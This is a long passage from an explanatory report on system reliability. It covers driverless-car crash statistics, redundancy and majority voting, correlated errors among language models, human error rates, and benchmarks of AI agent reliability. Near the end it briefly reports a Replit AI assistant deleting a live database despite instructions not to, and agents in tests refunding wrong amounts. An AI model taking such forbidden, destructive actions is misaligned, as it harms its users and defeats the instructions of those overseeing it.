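Crash rates vary greatly from place to place. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would show a 66 percent reduction, instead of the 90 percent found by comparing them with San Francisco drivers. Waymo therefore uses local figures, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, used this method. The method cannot adjust for the time of day, because public data on human mileage are annual averages. None of the cities has much snow.

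Driverless car companies must report even minor crashes to the federal government, but people do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag figures show a similar reduction without any correction, so the result doesn't depend on it.

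About 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Including these in a comparison with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo's cars look far worse than they are. Researchers also have to use the same unit for Waymo and for human drivers. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles.

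The benchmark for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and cars without modern safety features. A driverless car could beat this average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo reports that an insurance study covering 25 million miles found 92 percent fewer injury claims for its cars than for all human-driven cars, and 90 percent fewer than for recent human-driven models. This suggests that newer cars explain little of the difference, but nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers.

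Waymo has an interest in these results, so an independent study is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. The overall crash rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

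Some of the judgements about what people would report could be wrong, but probably not enough of them to reverse the result. The researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes, and the two rates would be equal only if there had been about 203. Waymo's advantage varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because companies do not have to report their mileage and the others did not volunteer it.

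These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. They do not cover snow, motorways or other companies' cars. They also combine different kinds of crash, and the reduction varies between them, which is a practical form of the reference class problem. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

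### When an update makes old evidence stale

Waymo changes its software frequently, and the published figures combine every version. By Daniels and Tudor's standard, the count should restart at each change unless the developers can show that the change does not matter. Waymo replies that vehicle researchers often combine different versions, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It relies on separate tests to approve each new version.

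The trend partly supports Waymo. After about 170 million miles, Waymo had reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 83 percent fewer airbag crashes and 92 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The figures hardly changed over the next 100 million miles, so later versions cannot have been much worse on average.

An average over many versions is weak evidence about the newest one. At four million miles a week, Waymo's rates imply two or three injury crashes a week but only one crash with serious injuries or deaths every five months. If an update doubled both rates, the company would probably notice the extra injury crashes within about a month, but it might need more than a year to notice the change in the most serious crashes. Tracking injury crashes therefore gives an early warning only if the two rates rise together. An update could introduce a rare and deadly fault without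 causing more of the less serious crashes.

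## How fallible parts can make a reliable whole

Nobody can test a single part for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. But evaluators can measure ordinary error rates, such as one in 1,000, and engineers can try to combine parts with such rates into a system that fails far less often than any single part. Their success depends mostly on whether the parts fail on the same occasions.

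### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. Other combinations give these chances of finishing without a mistake:

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
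|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For a 90 percent chance of completing a million steps, the error rate per step would have to be about one in ten million.

These figures change if mistakes cluster. Suppose an office gives each clerk a batch of 100 invoices. If every clerk gets 1 percent of invoices wrong at random, only 37 percent of batches are free of mistakes. If one clerk in 100 gets every invoice wrong and the others make no mistakes, 99 percent of batches are free of mistakes, although the overall error rate is the same. Clustering therefore makes chains more reliable, but it makes backups less reliable, because a backup helps only if it works when something else has failed.

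### Three machines and a vote

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how far redundancy can improve reliability. The work began as lectures at the California Institute of Technology and was published in 1956.

Suppose three machines answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability p, and a voter passes on the majority answer. Exactly two machines are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The probability of a wrong majority is the sum of these:

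3p² − 2p³.

If p is 1 percent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. Voting at every step of the 100-step task would raise its chance of success from 37 to 97 percent. Voting helps only if each machine is right more than half the time. If each is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 percent of the time.

With only two machines, designers have to choose which kind of mistake to reduce. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days. If detectors fail independently, they can be combined in these ways:

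| Arrangement | Attacks missed | False alarms on quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% |
| Two, with an alarm if either reacts | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two, with an alarm only if both react | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three, with a majority vote | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The voter can also fail. If it reverses its output with probability e, the final answer is wrong with probability

e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³),

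which is never less than e when p is below one half. In a long calculation with a vote at every stage, the error rate settles at roughly e + 3e² if e is small. If e is one sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards one half, and the output becomes no better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann proved that designers could control errors in this way in any network without loops, provided that each component failed less than about 0.7 percent of the time. But the method roughly tripled the number of components for each further layer, so a network ten layers deep would need about 59,000 components. He called this impractical and proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires. At intervals, the wires would be randomly grouped in threes, and a majority vote within each group would remove errors. If 10 percent of the wires were wrong, voting without faults would reduce this to 2.8 percent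 after one round and 0.2 percent after two. With enough wires, designers could make the machine as reliable as they liked without improving its components.

The formula for three machines requires their errors to be independent. Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that the final error rate would be no more than the sum of the three machines' error rates and the voter's. Three machines that always fail together are no more reliable than one. If they always fail in pairs, voting is less reliable than using a single machine, because machines that are each wrong 1 percent of the time will produce a wrong majority 1.5 percent of the time. Three copies of the Thule program, given the same echoes, would all have mistaken the moon for a missile attack.

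### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that versions written separately would not share faults. Writing a program several times was expensive, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

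*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all used the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

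The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in 1,000. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if they had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

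Voting would still have helped. The published counts show that an average program failed about 700 times in a million. Three programs chosen at random would have lacked a correct majority about 37 times in a million, a nineteenfold improvement. But if failures had been independent, this would have happened only about once in a million.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles as a shortcut for comparing the angles. This is sound in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to round their numbers, and the cosines of different small angles can round to the same value. The programs also had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. One of these students' programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times,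 and the first failed whenever the second did.

The students' similar training does not fully explain the result. Every common fault found in a preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not have greatly reduced the shared failures.

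Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works, and they warned that their result might not apply to other programs. Theirs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately.

The experiment shows that engineers cannot assume that versions fail independently, and they usually cannot establish this by testing either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 10,000 cases. To show that they fail together no more than once in 100 million cases, engineers would need about 300 million trials without a joint failure, as many as they would need to test the pair without assuming independence. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*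 that experiments cannot justify the assumption for systems that must be extremely reliable.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of cases are hard, and two versions of a program each fail on an independently chosen tenth of the hard cases and on no others. Each version fails on 1 case in 1,000. Both fail on a hundredth of the hard cases, or 1 case in 10,000, whereas multiplying their separate failure rates would give 1 in 1,000,000. The product is too low because when one version fails, the case must be hard, so the other has a 10 percent chance of failing too.

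Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Douglas Miller. The probability that versions A and B both fail is

pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here θA and θB are the two versions' chances of failing on a particular case, and the last term is their covariance, which measures how much the same cases tend to be hard for both. In the example, the product is 0.000001 and the covariance is 0.000099, so nearly all the joint failures come from shared difficulty.

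The covariance can also be negative. If every case that was hard for A were easy for B, the two would never fail together. Engineers therefore try to make versions differ in ways that affect which cases are hard for each. In nuclear plants, for example, one protection channel may measure temperature and another pressure. Airbus has used different programs in its flight controls for many years, apparently without a critical failure in those systems. But each program may have been very reliable on its own, so we cannot tell from this record how much the differences helped.

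Adding voters does not help with cases that most of them get wrong. If each voter has a 60 percent chance of failing on a hard case, a panel is more likely to fail on it than a single voter is. As the panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which a typical voter is wrong more than half the time.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Several companies now sell language models, so users can ask more than one and take the majority answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models tended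 to share mistakes even when they came from different companies.

This measures whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may come from tempting wrong answers or from mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate models appear to share errors. But other studies found that models also tend to fail on the same questions.

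Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. Each model was wrong on about a third of the 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimated the panel's worth in independent votes with a standard formula:

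k / (1 + (k − 1)c),

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings.

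Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally good and unbiased, averaging their forecasts reduces the squared error by about 53 percent when the correlation is 0.2, but only about 15 percent when it is 0.77.

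Correlations between pairs do not settle how well a larger group will do. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions. These are two possible patterns of mistakes:

| Question | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both patterns, each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models shares exactly one mistake. But a majority vote gets three questions right in the first pattern and only one in the second. Someone who always knew which model to trust would get three right in the first pattern and all four in the second.

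Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations between models cannot determine how often all of them are wrong. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2 percent), so no such method could score above 94.8 percent. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3 percent, though with so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

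Even when at least one model answers correctly, users may be unable to tell which. In Chen's *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. When the models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Chen also trained programs to choose the right model for each question, but they did little or no better than always using the best one.

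These comparisons are slightly unfair to voting, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the scores. A user who doesn't know which model is best may still gain from a panel, and Kohli cites an earlier study in which panels beat the average judge. Chen also found that when models were of similar quality, a varied group did better than repeated answers from similar models. But a large majority is much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of votes. Pan and colleagues likewise warn engineers not to multiply the error rates of several AI agents built on the same model.

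### A million steps without a mistake

Voting worked much better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

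The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new positions. The program repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system completed every move correctly.

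A lead of three votes is surprisingly powerful. Suppose each call is right with probability p and always gives the same answer when it is wrong. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the original's. This holds for every sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

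1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each call is wrong once in 1,000 times and the winning answer must lead by three votes (k = 3), the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps, and the chance of completing all the moves is about 99.9 percent. With a lead of two, the chance is about 35 percent. The necessary lead grows slowly with the length of the task, because at this error rate each extra vote allows a task about 1,000 times as long.

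Several features of the task made this possible:

- The researchers supplied a correct strategy, so the model had only to follow instructions.
- The steps were small and similar, and the positions of the disks and the previous move gave each call all it needed to know about the past.
- Each step had one right answer, so the program could compare votes exactly.
- Repeated calls rarely made the same mistake. When the researchers tried 10,000 steps twice, the model got none of them wrong both times.

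The last feature is the main difference from the studies of shared errors. The model's mistakes in following the strategy were mostly random slips, which a second attempt is unlikely to repeat. Asking again would not help if the model had learned the wrong rule of Colombian law. Even in the puzzle, some steps were unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to give a wrong answer than the right one on even a single step, the whole run would probably have failed.

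Voting on each step also cannot correct a bad plan. The strategy in the experiment works only for an even number of disks, so with 21 disks the model could follow it perfectly and still move the whole tower to the wrong peg. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the execution of a plan, and that some important problems may not divide into such small steps. A short conventional program can solve the puzzle, so the experiment is useful as a demonstration of error correction rather than as a practical method.

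### A complex system with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the problem of shared difficulty when one of two systems is very simple. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which either of two protection systems can shut down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults. Regulators accepted it at one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system does much less and uses fixed wiring instead of software.

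The backup system is simple enough that it may contain no design faults. Assessors can therefore ask how likely it is to be perfect, meaning that no fault in it could ever cause a critical failure. Let pA be the probability that the primary system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby proved that, leaving aside broken hardware, the pair fails with probability at most pA × pB. The proof has four steps.

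1. The pair fails only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect backup never fails, so the pair can fail only if the primary system fails and the backup is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the primary system does. The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most the probability that the primary system fails and the backup is imperfect.
4. If pA and pB are known, these two events are independent, so their joint probability is pA × pB.

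The fourth step assumes independence, as did the claim that Knight and Leveson disproved, but between different events. Two programs can fail together because they face the same hard demand, whereas whether the backup is perfect does not depend on which demand arises. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this with two urns. Drawing a ball from the first urn selects a demand, and the ball is black if the primary system will fail on it. Drawing from the second selects a backup from those the same development process might have produced, and the ball is black if the backup is imperfect. The colour of one ball has no effect on the colour of the other.

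If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This rate is an average over the backups that might have been built. If the actual backup is perfect, the pair never fails, but if it is imperfect, the pair may fail as often as the primary system alone.

The result combines reliability with correctness. Engineers can estimate pA from random tests, and they can reduce pB by simplifying the backup and proving that it meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby thought values of pB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 were credible, but admitted that nobody had experience estimating them. Tests alone are weak evidence of perfection, because a program that fails once in a billion demands would pass almost any test that a perfect one would. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended the result to backups that are nearly perfect. If a nearly perfect backup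 may still fail with a small probability q, the limit becomes pA × pB + q(1 − pB).

### Doubts that affect both systems

In practice, assessors do not know pA or pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose they think it equally likely that the engineers were good or careless. If the engineers were good, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001, and if they were careless, both figures are 19 times as high. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 0.00001. But the two possible products average about 0.000018, so multiplying the averages makes the pair look almost twice as reliable as it should.

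The most serious link is the possibility that both systems have the same wrong specification. If the engineers have misunderstood when a reactor needs to shut down, the primary system may fail and the backup may have been proved correct against the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby give this kind of shared fault a probability C and assume that it would make both systems fail on every demand. The limit then becomes approximately

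C + pA × pB.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which matches the recommended limit on such claims in the British nuclear industry. With pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the pair's limit is two in 100,000. Reducing both pA and pB to one in 10,000 would cut their product to one in 100 million, but the limit would still be slightly above one in 100,000. Assessors could not use this formula to support Sizewell B's overall target of one failure in ten million demands unless they were far more confident that the two systems had no fault in common.

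Littlewood and Rushby also describe a method that gives a level of confidence instead of a single probability. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 percent sure that pA is below one in 10,000 and 90 percent sure that pB is too, they can be at least 85 percent sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. This holds even if their doubts are linked, but it leaves up to 15 percent doubt about the actual failure rate.

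An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had such a shared fault. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The aircraft had two computers for controlling the movement of fuel and used whichever appeared healthier. The one it selected could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarms unless both computers had failed. The same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer had therefore disabled both the fuel control and the independent warning. The crew declared an emergency and landed safely in Amsterdam.

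## Measured error rates of people and AI agents

Most of the systems described so far also depend on people, such as the officers at NORAD or the operators of a reactor. To calculate a system's overall failure rate, engineers therefore need error rates for people as well as machines. They began estimating human error rates decades before anyone tested AI agents, and faced several of the same difficulties.

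### How analysts assign error rates to operators

In human reliability analysis, an analyst divides a job into steps, estimates the chance of a mistake at each step and combines the results. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983). It gives these chances that an operator will accidentally skip a given step:

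| Situation | Chance of skipping the step |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 written steps, ticked off one by one | 0.001 |
| More than 10 written steps, ticked off | 0.003 |
| More than 10 written steps, not ticked off | 0.01 |
| Written steps exist but the operator ignores them | 0.05 |

If mistakes are independent, an operator who ticks off each step of a 100-step procedure has about a 26 percent chance of skipping at least one, compared with 63 percent for an operator who doesn't. Many skipped steps do no harm, and the analyst also allows for the chance that someone will notice and correct them.

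The analyst then adjusts for stress. For an experienced operator, a heavy workload doubles the chance of error on step-by-step tasks and increases it fivefold on tasks that need constant monitoring and decisions. The handbook sets the chance of error at one in four for a task such as diagnosis during a frightening emergency.

Finally, the analyst allows for dependence between mistakes. Suppose an operator makes a mistake 30 times in 10,000, and a colleague who checks the work would normally miss a mistake with probability N = 0.1. A colleague who trusts the operator may check less carefully. The handbook has five levels of dependence:

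| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the mistake | With N = 0.1 | Mistakes left per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 3 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 7 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 17 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 30 |

Even low dependence limits the value of a check. However small N is, the checker still misses at least one mistake in 20.

Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgement for their figures. Plants kept some records of mistakes but seldom recorded how often operators performed each step correctly, so analysts could not calculate a rate.

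### Checking the predictions against real crews

In a British study published in 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 assessors to estimate error rates for 30 tasks whose real rates the researchers knew. Ten assessors used THERP and the others used one of two similar methods. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate, and 38 percent were within a factor of three. If an assessor estimated one in 100, the real rate could easily be one in 30 or one in 300. Such estimates are accurate enough to identify the riskiest steps in a job, but not to show that a plant meets a strict target.

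The International HRA Empirical Study, which ran from about 2007, compared analysts' predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. The crews had to deal with a burst tube in a steam generator. One of the 14 crews failed to find and isolate the damaged generator in time in the simpler version of the accident, and seven failed in the more complicated version.

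In another task, crews had to stop a leak from a relief valve within a time limit. All seven crews failed when the indicator wrongly showed the valve as closed, and all seven succeeded when it showed the valve as open. The crews were equally skilled in both cases, but in the first the indicator misled them about the state of the plant.

Teams of analysts often estimated error probabilities for the same task that differed by a factor of ten or more, and many were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In a later American study, several teams applied the same method and their results still differed widely. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the analyst rather than the method.

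Simulators can test only part of such a prediction, and the handbook's smallest probabilities remain the least tested. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent, so the result cannot confirm a prediction of one in 1,000.

### What fingerprint examiners got wrong, and whether they did it twice

Researchers can measure human error rates directly when the task is short and they know the right answers. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues did this in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print, like those found at crime scenes, and a clear print taken from a known finger. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. These are the decisions on latent prints that the examiners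 had judged good enough for an identification:

| Decision | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (same finger) | 3,663 | 6 |
| Exclusion (different fingers) | 450 | 3,622 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 |

Examiners wrongly matched fingerprints from different fingers about 0.1 percent of the time, and wrongly excluded prints from the same finger 7.5 percent of the time. Only five examiners made a false match, but 85 percent made at least one false exclusion. A false match could help to convict an innocent person, and examiners seem to set a much higher standard for a match than for an exclusion.

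About seven months later, the researchers retested 72 of the examiners, each on 25 pairs from the first test. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), they reported that examiners repeated 89 percent of their identifications and 90 percent of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. The changes were concentrated on certain pairs, especially those the examiners considered difficult.

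Examiners repeated none of the four false matches that were retested and 30 percent of the false exclusions, so a second look by the same examiner might catch most such errors. No two examiners in the first study made the same false match, so a second examiner would probably have caught all six. However, these counts of false matches are small, and a checker who knows the first examiner's conclusion may be influenced by it.

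The error rates do not transfer directly to police work. The examiners were volunteers who knew researchers were testing them, they worked without a second examiner, and the researchers deliberately included many difficult pairs.

### Twelve measurements of AI agents

AI agents are easier to retest than people because a tester can repeat a task without the agent remembering the first attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds.

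Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed details such as date formats. They then calculated twelve scores in four groups:

| Group | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
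| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, separates successes from failures, and is accurate overall |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm the violations do |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

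### A score that rewards consistent failure

The most important repeatability score uses only successes and failures. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and 0 when p is one half. An agent that fails every time therefore gets a perfect score. The researchers designed the score this way to measure repeatability separately from success.

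The score equals twice the probability that two independent attempts agree, minus 1. Two attempts agree if both succeed, with probability p², or both fail, with probability (1 − p)², so the score is (2p − 1)². If two attempts agree 90 percent of the time, for example, the score is 0.8. The fingerprint examiners repeated about 90 percent of their decisions, but they chose among three answers and waited seven months between attempts, so the comparison with agents is only rough.

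Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 percent of their attempts. The first always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The second has a 60 percent chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.04. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they cannot do this with the second.

The score can also fall while an agent gets better. If its chance of success rises from 10 to 70 percent on every task, its score drops from 0.64 to 0.16, because it used to fail almost every time and now gets mixed results. This may partly explain the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found, and why smaller models were often at least as repeatable as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, but smaller models may instead be repeatable because they fail more tasks every time.

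Five attempts per task also make the score slightly too high. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five attempts cannot split evenly between successes and failures, and chance sometimes makes the split more uneven, so the agent will score 0.2 on average.

### Once in five attempts or every time

AI developers often count a task as solved if an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. Others count it only if every attempt succeeds. For an agent with a 90 percent chance on each attempt, the results over five attempts are very different:

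- The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999 percent.
- The chance of five successes is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

The first figure is useful when a good result is easy to recognise. A mathematician with a proof checker can let an AI fail four times and keep the fifth proof. The second figure suits an airline, where the AI gets one attempt at each customer's request and a correct fifth refund does not undo four wrong ones.

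The gap depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If an agent always succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and never on the other 10 percent, both figures are 90 percent. Reporting the two together therefore gives some of the same information as the repeatability score. Pan and colleagues would tighten the stricter test by also requiring every attempt to leave the right records and cause no unwanted side effects.

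### Faulty answer keys

Twenty-four of the 50 airline tasks in the original benchmark contained errors, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If correct work on the faulty tasks were always graded as a failure, a perfect agent would score just 52 percent on the full set.

The agents were considerably more accurate on the corrected set than on the full set, and their confidence matched their results better. On a faulty task, an agent could be confident and right but look overconfident because its answer was marked wrong. Repeatability did not improve reliably, understandably, since a wrong answer key causes the same good answer to be marked wrong every time, and the agent then appears to fail consistently.

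The corrected set has only 26 tasks, so each task is almost four percent of the total. Running a task five times does not add new tasks to the set. Small differences between models on the airline tasks could therefore easily be due to chance.

The researchers list other limits. They used only two benchmarks and one set of software tools for each, although the tools can affect reliability too. An AI judged the safety violations, so its mistakes affect the results. The researchers chose and weighted the scores partly by subjective judgment. They left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Where possible, they set the models to produce the least random output, which may make agents look more repeatable than they are in normal use.

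### Whether capable agents need separate reliability scores

A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly repeatable, and would be right to be certain every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, that developers keep making the tasks harder, and that two equally accurate agents can still need different safeguards.

An agent with average success rate a cannot have an average repeatability score below (2a − 1)². The score therefore adds a lot of information at 75 percent success, where it can be anything from 0.25 to 1, and little at 99 percent, where it must be at least 0.96. The measure of overall confidence also depends on the success rate. Suppose one agent is right half the time and always states 50 percent confidence, and another is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent. Each agent's stated confidence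 matches its success rate, but the scoring rule gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.91.

The safety scores are useful even when accuracy is high, because failures differ in severity. An agent that succeeds on 99 percent of tasks might misname a folder on the remaining 1 percent, or it might delete a company's records. The researchers mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

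Their newest models date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. The test measured the quality of the agents' work, not its consistency across repeated attempts, but it supports the reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks.

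### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

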